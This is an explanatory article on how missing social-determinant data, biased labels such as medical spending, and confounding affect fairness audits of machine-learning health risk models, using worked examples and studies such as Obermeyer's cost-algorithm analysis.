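# Social determinants of health and confounding in machine-learning models of health outcomes

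## Social conditions, prediction models and tests of fairness

Social determinants of health are the living and working conditions that affect people's health, such as income, education, housing and access to care. Hospitals and insurers use machine-learning models, prediction rules that a computer fits to past cases, to estimate who will fall ill, die or need expensive treatment. Developers usually build these models from clinical and billing records, which contain little about social conditions. As a result, a model can pass the usual tests of fairness and still direct less help to people whose health is worse for social reasons. Its output can also mislead anyone asking why one group is sicker than another, because income or housing may affect both the contents of a patient's record and the patient's health, a problem statisticians call confounding.

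### Social conditions and gaps in health

In 2008 a commission of the World Health Organization (WHO) defined social determinants as the conditions in which people "are born, grow, live, work and age". *Machine Learning in Population and Public Health* (Chunara, Zhao and Mhasawade, 2020) adopts this wording for model builders. Healthy People 2030, a US government programme of health targets, sorts the determinants into five domains: economic stability, education, access to health care, neighbourhood and built environment, and social and community context. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical models, reports that such audits rarely measure all five domains in one study.

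Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, reserve the term "social determinants" for features of a place or institution that many people share, such as school funding or air quality. The broader usage common in health care also includes a patient's own income and housing.

A health disparity is a difference in health or care between social groups that is linked to social disadvantage. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) reports life expectancy at birth of 78.9 years for White Americans, 74.8 for Black Americans and 71.1 for American Indian and Alaska Native people. Death rates also differ widely by income. In *Sex and All-Cause Mortality in the US, 1999 to 2019*, men in the lowest quarter of income relative to the poverty line died at a rate of 1,591 per 100,000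 a year, compared with 726 in the highest quarter. For women the rates were 1,616 and 555. These figures don't show how much of these gaps low income causes, since illness can also make people poor.

### Why the records contain so little

Hospitals can record social problems using "Z codes", which are part of the international classification of diseases that they use for billing. These codes cover difficulties with housing, work, education and the like, but staff seldom enter them. Chatterjee, Macneal and Roberts (2025), in *Measurement Bias in Documentation of Social Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined the records of 7.07 million people whom hospitals admitted in 2022 under Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. Only 2.1% had a Z code. Among patients who also had full coverage from Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low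 incomes, the share was 3.7%.

Records for children have the same gap. Akinwunmi, Galusha and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing pediatric department documentation of patient social needs with ICD-10 Z-codes*, found Z codes for 1.9% of 59,867 paediatric outpatients in a Connecticut health system in 2019 and 2020. In 2020, 12.6% of the state's children lived in food-insecure households. They give several likely reasons for the shortfall. Insurers do not pay separately for Z codes, so busy clinicians gain little by entering them. Many clinicians prefer to describe a family's circumstances in free-text notes, which are harder to aggregate. Families with the greatest needs also often have trouble getting to appointments, so clinicians have fewer chances to record those needs.

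Missing Z codes do more damage than they would if staff left them out at random. Chatterjee and colleagues found that, within the same hospital, staff recorded these codes for 2.8% of the patients with the fewest serious conditions and 1.5% of those with the most, perhaps because urgent medical problems leave less time for questions about housing. This creates a spurious association between having a recorded social problem and a lower risk of death. If builders add Z codes to a model without knowing this, the model could give lower risk scores to people in worse circumstances. Even a code whose meaning seems plain can be unreliable. *Physician explanation of Z-coded homelessness in medicaid claims* reviews research suggesting that the code for homelessness misses many homeless people and marks some who are not homeless.

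Pressure on US hospitals to collect this information has recently eased. Medicare's quality-reporting programme introduced two measures on screening inpatients for social needs but has since removed both, according to Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026).

### How a risk model is trained and used

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports survey results showing that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Predictive AI here includes any statistical or machine-learning tool that sorts patients or gives them a risk score. One of its main uses is to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care. About 74% of the hospitals using such tools had checked at least some of them for bias, but the survey results do not show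 what those checks involved.

To train a model, the builder collects records of past patients. Each record contains inputs X from one period, such as age, diagnoses and earlier admissions, and an outcome Y from a later period, such as whether the patient fell ill within a year. In this example, Y = 1 if the patient fell ill and Y = 0 if not. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that turns X into a score s and keeps the scores close to the outcomes.

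One common measure of closeness is the squared difference between the score s and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient fell ill and 0 otherwise. Suppose a share p of the patients with a given set of inputs fell ill. If they all receive the score s, the average squared difference is p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which is smallest when s = p. The model therefore approximates r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of illness given the inputs. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this probability the true risk.

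"Similar" here means similar only in the recorded inputs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a procedure using only those inputs cannot distinguish between people whose inputs are identical. If a homeless patient and a patient with secure housing have the same age, diagnoses and admissions, they get the same score, which is an average over both kinds of patient.

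The builder next checks the model on patients whose records were not used in training. If it performs well enough, the hospital applies it to current patients. A typical use is a care-management programme, in which nurses telephone or visit people at high risk. The programme has limited places, so managers choose a cut-off t and offer a place to everyone whose score is at least t. The variable D is 1 for a patient who gets an offer and 0 for one who does not.

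### Five causal terms

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second, at least for some people. Five terms come up repeatedly in work on social conditions and risk models, and each has a simple diagram.

The label is the recorded outcome that builders train a model to predict. It may differ from the outcome people care about. A diagnosis, for instance, enters the record only if the patient is ill and also reaches a doctor:

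`illness → recorded diagnosis (label) ← access to care`

A proxy is a recorded variable that analysts use in place of one that nobody recorded. Chatterjee and colleagues had no direct data on patients' incomes, so they used Medicaid coverage as one proxy for low income:

`low income (not recorded) → Medicaid coverage (proxy)`

Proxies for social conditions often describe an area rather than a person, but they can be informative on average. *Healthy life expectancy by national area deprivation, England and Wales* (2026), a bulletin from the UK's Office for National Statistics, reports that male life expectancy was 73.2 years in the most deprived tenth of English areas and 83.6 in the least deprived tenth. However, each area has about 1,500 residents, and the bulletin warns that not all of them experience the same level of deprivation.

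A confounder is a common cause of two variables. It makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. People without stable housing may miss more appointments, because letters do not reach them, and may also fall ill more often, because they sleep badly or live with damp:

`missed appointments ← unstable housing → illness`

Housing affects both whether patients miss appointments and whether they become ill. If the data do not include housing, missed appointments will appear to be linked to illness. This is unmeasured confounding, in which a common cause is missing from the data.

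A mediator lies on the causal path between two other variables and passes an effect along. If a low income forces a family into poor housing and the housing makes them ill, housing is a mediator of the effect of income:

`low income → unstable housing → illness`

Housing is a confounder in one of these diagrams and a mediator in the other. A variable's role depends on its place in a particular causal question, so an analyst cannot determine that role from the variable alone.

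Selection bias is distortion that arises because who enters the data depends on the variables under study:

`insurance → presence in hospital data ← illness`

Suppose that 100 insured and 100 uninsured people are equally healthy, with 10 seriously ill people in each group. All the seriously ill people go to hospital. Of the other 90 in each group, 40 insured people go with minor complaints, but only 5 uninsured people do, because of the cost. The hospital's data contain 50 insured patients, of whom 20% are seriously ill, and 15 uninsured patients, of whom 67% are. An analyst with only these data might wrongly conclude that uninsured people are much sicker.

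### What prediction can do without causal assumptions

A builder who only wants accurate scores can ignore most of these distinctions. P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the proportion of patients with inputs x who fall ill, so anyone can check a prediction of it by counting whether about one in five new patients with a score of 20% falls ill. This check works without an explanation of why the inputs and the outcome are associated, as long as the new patients resemble the old ones.

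Missed appointments might be associated with illness because unstable housing causes both, or because patients who miss appointments go without treatment. Either explanation could produce the same data, and a model with missed appointments as an input would predict equally well under both. But a hospital that wants to reduce illness needs to know which is right. Paying for taxis to the clinic would help if missed treatment is the cause, but not if housing causes both and the appointments themselves make no difference.

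A claim about the source of a disparity, like the claim about taxis, is about what would happen under different conditions. If one group is sicker because of its housing, it would be healthier in better housing. Nobody has observed the group under those conditions, so counting cases cannot show whether the claim is true. The analyst has to assume a causal diagram and defend it with outside knowledge, and the conclusion depends on that diagram being right.

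Tang and colleagues studied breast-cancer screening in a US health system with about 45,000 patients and one screening guideline for all its regions. Among White women, those in the most deprived areas were on average more than three years older at their first screening than those in the least deprived areas. A model can use this difference to predict who will be screened late, but the difference alone does not establish the cause. Tang and colleagues think it is consistent with differences in transport and access to care, but they state that their simulations of earlier screening do not support causal claims about such barriers. Their caution is appropriate because women in the two kinds of area may differ in many other ways.

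### Three tests of fairness

Most audits of risk models compare groups (G) defined by race, sex or a similar characteristic. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) lists the following three tests among common fairness measures for risk models.

**Calibration within groups** means that a score has the same meaning in every group. Of the people in group A with a score of 20%, about 20% fall ill, and the same is true in group B:

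`P(Y = 1 | s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g`

Kleinberg and colleagues explain why one would want a score to mean the same risk in every group. If a score of 20% meant a real risk of 15% in one group and 25% in another, a doctor would have an incentive to treat patients with equal scores differently according to their group.

**Equalised odds** concerns decisions and not scores. Among people who go on to fall ill, the model must select the same share in every group, and among people who stay well it must also select the same share in every group:

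`P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0`

The idea is that two people with the same eventual outcome should have the same chance of an offer, whichever group they belong to.

**Demographic parity** is simpler still. The model must select the same share of every group, whatever the rates of illness:

`P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)`

Demographic parity makes most sense when people think the groups have an equal claim to what is offered. It is harder to defend for medical help when one group is sicker, because helping the groups at the same rate leaves more of the sicker group's need unmet.

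### A two-group example

An invented example shows what these tests detect and miss. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. In A, 200 patients have unstable housing, and in B, 600 do. In both groups, 20% of patients with stable housing and 40% of those with unstable housing fall ill within a year.

| | Stable housing | Unstable housing | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 of 800 fall ill | 80 of 200 fall ill | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
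| Group B | 80 of 400 fall ill | 240 of 600 fall ill | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

Group B is sicker than group A, but once a patient's housing is known, the patient's group adds nothing to the prediction. Tang and colleagues make a similar assumption in a model of college admissions, where race is unrelated to academic preparation among applicants from the same region. The housing assumption is a simplification, since discrimination can harm one group more than another even when both live in the same conditions. It is useful here because it makes clear that the people at high risk are the 800 with unstable housing, 200 of whom are in A.

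Suppose a hospital offers a place in a care programme to anyone with a score of at least 30%, and consider three models.

The first model has no inputs. It gives everyone the overall rate of illness as their score, which is 560 out of 2,000, or 28%. Nobody reaches the cut-off, so nobody gets help. The model satisfies demographic parity, because it selects 0% of each group, and equalised odds, because it selects 0% of both future cases and non-cases in each group. It fails calibration within groups, because everyone scores 28% but the actual rate is 24% in group A and 32% in group B.

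The second model's only input is group, so it gives every patient in A a score of 24% and every patient in B 32%. These scores match the groups' rates of illness, so the model is perfectly calibrated within groups. With a cut-off of 30%, the hospital offers a place to all 1,000 patients in B, including 400 with stable housing and a real risk of 20%. It offers no places to the 200 patients in A with unstable housing, whose real risk is 40%.

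The third model uses housing as its input. Its scores are 20% for people with stable housing and 40% for people with unstable housing, and they are calibrated in both groups. The hospital now selects the 200 people in A and the 600 in B who are at high risk.

| Model | Selected in A | Selected in B | Future cases selected | Calibration within groups | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
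| No inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 of 560 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Group | 0 | 1,000 | 320 of 560 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Housing | 200 | 600 | 320 of 560 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The group model and the housing model pass and fail the same tests. They also reach the same number of future cases, although the housing model uses 800 places instead of 1,000. An auditor who saw only the last three columns could not tell them apart, and would not know that the group model leaves out every high-risk patient in A. An auditor who insisted on equalised odds or demographic parity would prefer the model that helps nobody. The housing model fails equalised odds because it selects 33% of future cases in A and 75% in B. This kind of failure is normal in accurate models when groups differ in their rates of illness.

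The group model is perfectly calibrated within each group, and so passes a fairness test that many people regard as the minimum for a trustworthy score. But this kind of calibration concerns only averages. A score of 24% is right for group A as a whole but wrong for each person in it, because it averages people whose risk is 20% with people whose risk is 40%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same weakness in lending. A bank that wanted to refuse loans to minority applicants could score people by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If applicants of different races within a neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by district. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a designer can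 produce the same effect without bad intent, by carelessly leaving out an important predictor. A designer whose records contain no housing data may have little choice but to leave housing out.

Few hospitals would use a model with group as its only input, but ordinary clinical inputs may predict a person's group reasonably well and their housing rather poorly. A model built on them will then behave partly like the group model. An audit by housing would expose the problem. The group model gives people with unstable housing an average score of 30%, although 40% of them fall ill, and people with stable housing an average score of about 27%, although 20% of them fall ill. Tang and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare outcomes across levels of deprivation as well as across races. However, an audit by housing requires the same housing data that the model lacked.

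Even the housing model can only direct places in a programme to the right people, and whether their risk falls depends on what the programme provides. Srivathsa and Rose (2026) go further in *Machine Learning for Health Should Consider Social Drivers of Health*, arguing that in many cases there may be no algorithm that promotes equity, so the root causes need direct attention. The example also favours all three models by assuming that the data record every illness, whereas real labels often miss illness in people who get less care.

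## Choosing the outcome the model predicts

Income, transport, insurance and housing can affect whether a patient's illness becomes a recorded diagnosis. Social conditions can therefore distort a model that uses recorded diagnoses as its label, even if none of its inputs describes those conditions.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) attributes missed diagnoses in medical data to substandard care and to barriers that keep vulnerable people from getting care. If doctors missed the same share of illness in every group, a model would underestimate everyone's risk in the same proportion. When the share differs between groups, a problem researchers call label bias, the model underestimates risk more for the groups whose illnesses are missed more often.

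### Undiagnosed illness in the two-group example

In the two-group example so far, the data record every illness. Suppose instead that doctors diagnose all the illness among patients with stable housing but only half of it among patients with unstable housing, and that nobody gets a false diagnosis. The patients are as ill as before, but the recorded rate of illness among those with unstable housing is now half the true rate.

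| | Stable housing | Unstable housing | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, truly ill | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) |
| Group A, diagnosed | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Group B, truly ill | 80 of 400 (20%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
| Group B, diagnosed | 80 of 400 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The recorded rate is 20% everywhere because it is the product of two numbers:

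`recorded rate = true rate × share of illness that doctors diagnose`

Patients with unstable housing have twice the risk of other patients, but doctors find only half of their illness, so the two differences cancel.

A model trained on these records gives everyone a score of 20%, whatever its inputs. It is calibrated within groups, because 20% of each group has a diagnosis. Like the earlier model with no inputs, it selects nobody at the 30% cut-off and so passes the other two tests. An auditor who runs all three tests on the recorded diagnoses will find nothing wrong, although the true rates of illness in the two groups are 24% and 32%.

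Adding housing data would not fix this model. The average squared difference between score and label is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with or without housing as an input, so a builder who keeps only the inputs that improve accuracy would discard it. On complete records, adding housing would have reduced that average from about 0.202 to 0.192. The builder would still have no reason to reconsider, because an error of 0.16 looks better than one of 0.192.

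The hospital could drop its cut-off and fill 800 places, but it would have to draw lots because everyone has the same score. On average, 320 places would go to people with unstable housing, and the programme would reach 224 of the 560 people who fall ill. The housing model from the original example, trained on complete records, gave all 800 places to people with unstable housing and reached 320 of the 560.

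The exact tie depends on doctors finding exactly half the illness. Other shares produce different errors:

| Share of illness diagnosed in unstable housing | Recorded rate, unstable housing | Recorded rate, group A | Recorded rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 24% | 32% |
| 75% | 30% | 22% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 16% | 19.2% | 17.6% |

At 75%, the gap between the groups appears half its true size. At 40%, group B appears healthier than group A, and a model with housing as an input would give the lowest scores to the people at highest risk. Better social data would then make decisions based on the model worse, because it would help the model identify the people who go undiagnosed, and the model would score them as healthy.

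### Spending as a measure of need

The best-known real case involves a label that most model builders would have thought safe. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can rarely study the workings of these products, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later health.

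The data covered primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All had insurance, 71% of them commercial and the rest Medicare. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment in its programme, and it asked primary-care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

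The algorithm's inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Black and White patients with the same score had similar spending. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that checked only whether the scores were calibrated to spending would therefore have found no problem.

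Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At equal scores, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier research, the team calculated that the blood pressure gap implied a 7.6% difference in mortality and the HbA1c gap implied a 30% difference.

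To measure how the health gap affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated selection without it. They took a White patient just above a cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on patients' actual conditions in the year that the algorithm was trying to predict, which would not be available to any model at the time of prediction. The 46.5% figure therefore measures the size of the disparity better than it predicts what a redesigned model could achieve.

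### Why equally sick patients cost different amounts

Care for Black patients in the sample cost more on average than care for White patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but Black patients also had more chronic conditions, an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Holding the specific conditions constant reduced the difference to $1,144.

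Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This pattern is consistent with Black patients getting less planned care and more care in a crisis, though spending data alone cannot show why.

Obermeyer and colleagues draw two broad explanations from earlier research. The first is poverty. Even an insured patient may live far from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave work or children, or not know when to seek help. Because race and income are associated in the United States, these barriers affect Black patients more. The second is that race affects care more directly, through discrimination, poor communication or distrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor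 was Black.

Spending was the wrong label for illness regardless of how much each explanation contributed, which the study did not measure. If one group gets less care for the same illness, an accurate forecast of spending will underestimate that group's illness. More data or a better learning algorithm would only make the forecast of spending more precise.

### Training the same model on other labels

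Predicting spending was a defensible choice. Health systems run care-management programmes partly to save money, insurers already hold complete cost data, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Formulas that pay insurers according to predicted spending have a similar weakness. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care-management programmes do not lower costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and home help rises. A label closer to that purpose might be the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, or the number of chronic conditions that flare up.

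The researchers trained three models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
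| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly on the usual measures. Each does best on the label it was trained to predict, and the largest gap in any of the first three columns is 4.4 percentage points. Yet the Black share of patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. A developer who compared only accuracy might miss this difference and treat the choice of label as a technical detail.

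Doctors had the final say for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health, it would have been 26.9%. Review by doctors was therefore weak protection against a bad label, even though they saw information from the patient's record along with the algorithm's output.

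The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and again found that Black patients were sicker than White patients at equal risk scores, with 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In this test on stored data, the excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvements in a later version, but they did not report in their paper what happened to patients afterwards.

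### Developments since 2019

The findings quickly drew official attention. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes a 2019 news story about a letter from New York's financial and health regulators to UnitedHealth Group. The regulators wanted to investigate whether an algorithm sold by Optum, a UnitedHealth company, was racially biased.

Obermeyer returned to the subject in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode about the industry's progress since his study. The discussion emphasises that a system's usefulness and fairness depend on the context around the data, however precisely the system analyses it. The cost algorithm is a good example, because its spending figures were correct and the error was reading them as figures for need.

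*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) says that hospitals are adopting AI for clinical and administrative work faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist calls on hospital leaders to audit tools for equity before buying them and to demand transparency from vendors. A hospital needs to know which label a vendor used to check whether that label suits its own patients. Runquist adds that the evidence is most extensive for bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

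The numbers from 2019 describe one product in one health system a decade ago, so they may not apply to the tools hospitals use now. But the same mechanism can arise wherever a label measures how much care people receive and some people receive less care for the same illness.

### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Replacing a label can also change the apparent explanation for a disparity. In 2021 a team that included Obermeyer studied pain from osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease that wears away the joint. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even among people whose X-rays show equally severe disease. Many researchers had inferred that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation.

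That inference depends on the X-ray grade being a good measure of severity. Radiologists commonly use the Kellgren-Lawrence grade. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) trace it to research on a White British population several decades ago. If the grade misses some causes of knee pain that are more common in other populations, comparing patients with the same grade will wrongly attribute that pain to causes outside the knee.

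The team trained a neural network to predict pain from the X-ray image alone. Its label was the pain score that patients themselves reported for each knee. Training and tuning used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people, and the team tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from another 1,295 people. The comparison then took three steps:

1. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients, on a scale with a standard deviation of 16.2 points.
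2. Among patients with the same radiologists' grade, the gap was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of the disparity.
3. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%.

The network also accounted for more of the gap in pain by income (32%, compared with 16% for the grade) and by education (30%, compared with 8%).

Among patients of the same race and social position, the network's scores still predicted pain better than the grade did, which suggests that the network was not just recognising race from the image and predicting pain from that. The network also accounted for more of the racial gap when its training data were diverse. When the team removed all Black patients from the training set, it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, whereas networks trained on diverse sets of the same size averaged 4.9 times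 as much.

These results support the view that X-rays contain signs of pain that the standard grade misses, but they do not identify those signs. Grote and Keeling object that the team gives no causal explanation for its view that the extra pain originates inside the knee. The network accounted for part of the racial gap only in a statistical sense, and 57% of the gap remained. The grade explained only 10% of the variation in pain between individuals, and the network only 16%.

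Patients' reports are also an imperfect label, since people with similar knees may describe their pain differently. But the choice of label could affect treatment, because doctors are more likely to offer knee replacement to patients with worse grades. In a simulation that defined eligibility by severe pain and a severe X-ray score, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%. The team called this analysis speculative and did not test whether the additional operations would help.

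### Causal conditions for an acceptable label

True health is rarely available as a label, so model builders need a way to decide which imperfect labels are acceptable. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) proposes a test based on causal diagrams. The condition a label must meet depends on whether it is an effect or a cause of the outcome that matters.

Diagnoses and spending are effects of illness:

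`true illness → label`

A label of this kind is unbiased if, among equally ill people, it does not depend on group:

`P(L = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(L = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0`

L is the label and Y is true illness. The recorded diagnoses in the two-group example fail this condition because doctors diagnosed 200 of the 240 ill people in group A (83%) but only 200 of the 320 in group B (63%). This bias arises because housing affects diagnosis and is worse in group B, not because any doctor treats patients differently based on their group. Mhasawade and colleagues allow for this case by including unrecorded causes that affect the label and differ between groups.

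Other labels are causes of the outcome. A builder might train a model to predict high blood pressure because strokes are too rare or too far in the future to use as a label:

`label → true outcome`

The requirement now runs the other way. Among people with the same value of the label, the true outcome must not depend on group:

`P(Y = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every value l`

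Blood pressure would fail if people in one group had more strokes at the same pressure, perhaps because they got worse treatment afterwards.

Mhasawade and colleagues then work out what can be learned about the true outcome by auditing a model on the label. Their audit checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group, as they do under any model calibrated within groups.

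| Type of label | If groups have equal label rates at equal scores | If groups have unequal label rates at equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased effect of illness | True rates are equal too, under extra assumptions | True rates are unequal too |
| Biased effect of illness | True rates are unequal, under extra assumptions | True rates may be equal or unequal |
| Unbiased cause of the outcome | True rates are equal too | True rates are unequal too, under extra assumptions |
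| Biased cause of the outcome | True rates are unequal, under extra assumptions | True rates may be equal or unequal |

The extra assumptions mostly rule out cases where separate effects happen to cancel or the label is too noisy to show a real difference. If a diagnosis label is unbiased, a failed audit is firm evidence of a problem, but a passed audit may only mean that the label was too noisy to show one. If the label is biased, a passed audit is a warning sign.

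The team checked these relationships on simulated data, where the true outcome was known. They generated 10,000 cases for each of four causal diagrams and trained models on half of the cases. A model trained on a biased label passed the audit when checked against that label, but failed when checked against the true outcome or either of the two unbiased labels. The failure was easier to see with the less noisy unbiased label.

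Mhasawade and colleagues also analysed the artificial patient records that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential originals. They trained a new model to predict spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, White patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions. An auditor looking only at spending might think the model was unfair to White patients and try to correct it by adding race as an input. When Mhasawade and colleagues did this, spending became equal at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. The gap probably widened because the model learned to predict lower spending for Black patients, which lowered their scores, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score as before.

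### How an auditor can detect a bad label

A label's correlation with health is a poor guide to whether the label is biased. Spending and illness are highly correlated, and the three labels that Obermeyer's team compared produced models of similar accuracy. An auditor needs a second measure of health to check whether the label relates to health in the same way in each group.

The basic check is to group patients into bands by score and compare the second measure across social groups within each band. Obermeyer's team did this with the number of chronic conditions. They counted conditions from diagnosis codes, but people who get less care may also get fewer diagnoses. If that happened to Black patients in the study, the true gap in health was larger than 26.3%. Mhasawade and colleagues assume that the count is unbiased, so their reanalysis has the same weakness.

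Laboratory values and vital signs avoid part of the problem, because a blood-sugar reading does not depend on whether a doctor later enters a code for diabetes. They are most useful when the auditor chooses measures tied to the illnesses the programme treats. But patients with poor access to care have fewer tests, so their readings are more often missing.

Testing rates can reveal a bad label. Suppose a diagnosis in the two-group example requires a blood test. Every patient with stable housing gets the test, but only a random half of those with unstable housing do. Doctors then find half of the cases among patients with unstable housing, as before.

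| | Tested | Positive | Positive share of those tested | Recorded rate in whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 of 1,000 | 200 | 22% | 20% |
| Group B | 700 of 1,000 | 200 | 29% | 20% |

The recorded rates are identical, but group B has fewer tests and a larger share of them are positive. An auditor can see this pattern without housing data, and it suggests that doctors are missing illness in group B. The shares of positive tests are still below the true rates of 24% and 32%, because tested people are more likely than the whole group to have stable housing.

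Doctors do not choose whom to test at random, which complicates the comparison. If they test people in one group only when their symptoms are severe, the share of positive tests will overstate that group's rate of illness. Unequal testing is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is not enough on its own to calculate a corrected rate.

Software can help auditors separate faulty labels from other causes of a disparity, but its results depend on which inputs they choose to examine. *KAISEN* describes a tool with one measure that rises when a model relies on inputs that stand in for group membership and another that rises when labels are noisy. In 48 test runs, the model caused the disparity, but the researchers deliberately gave the tool unrelated inputs to examine. The tool reported no material disparity in 36 runs and wrongly attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. The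 paper recommends that auditors choose and justify the inputs to examine before the audit and publish them with the result.

An auditor who knows how a label is biased can sometimes correct it. In the two-group example, doctors diagnose 50% of the illness among patients with unstable housing, so dividing the recorded rate of 20% by 0.5 gives the true rate of 40%. This correction requires housing data and a reliable estimate of how much illness doctors miss. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear how to identify a biased label when no unbiased one is available for comparison. Without an unbiased label, the hospital may have to collect new data, for instance by testing a random sample of patients whether or not they have sought care.

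## Deciding whether a social condition is a confounder or a pathway

When the records in the two-group example are complete, 24% of group A and 32% of group B fall ill, and the 8-point gap disappears among people with the same housing. Two analysts can accept these figures and still disagree about whether being in group B makes anyone ill. One may treat housing as a confounder, thinking that group membership and bad housing simply tend to occur together. The other may think that landlords turn members of group B away, which would make housing a mediator. The records look the same either way, so the analysts have to argue from what they know about housing.

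### The standard fairness model

To draw a full causal diagram, an analyst must decide for every pair of variables whether one affects the other, and in which direction. Clinical records can contain hundreds of variables, so few analysts could defend a full diagram. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) offers a shortcut called the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts the variables into four groups and does not have to work out how variables in the same group affect each other. One of the paper's examples is COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict whether people would reoffend within two years.

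| Box | What belongs in it | Variables in the COMPAS example |
|---|---|---|
| Group | The characteristic whose role is in question | Race |
| Confounders | Variables that may vary with group but that group does not affect | Age, gender |
| Mediators | Variables that group may affect | Juvenile offences, earlier offences, degree of the charge |
| Outcome | The result that differs between groups | Predicted reoffending |

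A difference between groups can then arise by three routes:

- Direct: `group → outcome`
- Indirect: `group → mediators → outcome`
- Confounded: `group ↔ confounders → outcome`

*FairCauseSyn* (2025) uses the same routes for health data, with age as an example of a confounder, and calls the confounded route "spurious".

The double-headed arrow means that two variables share an unmeasured cause. The model needs this arrow because a person's age or address cannot cause their race. Its confounder box therefore includes variables that only share an unmeasured cause with group, as well as the common causes usually called confounders.

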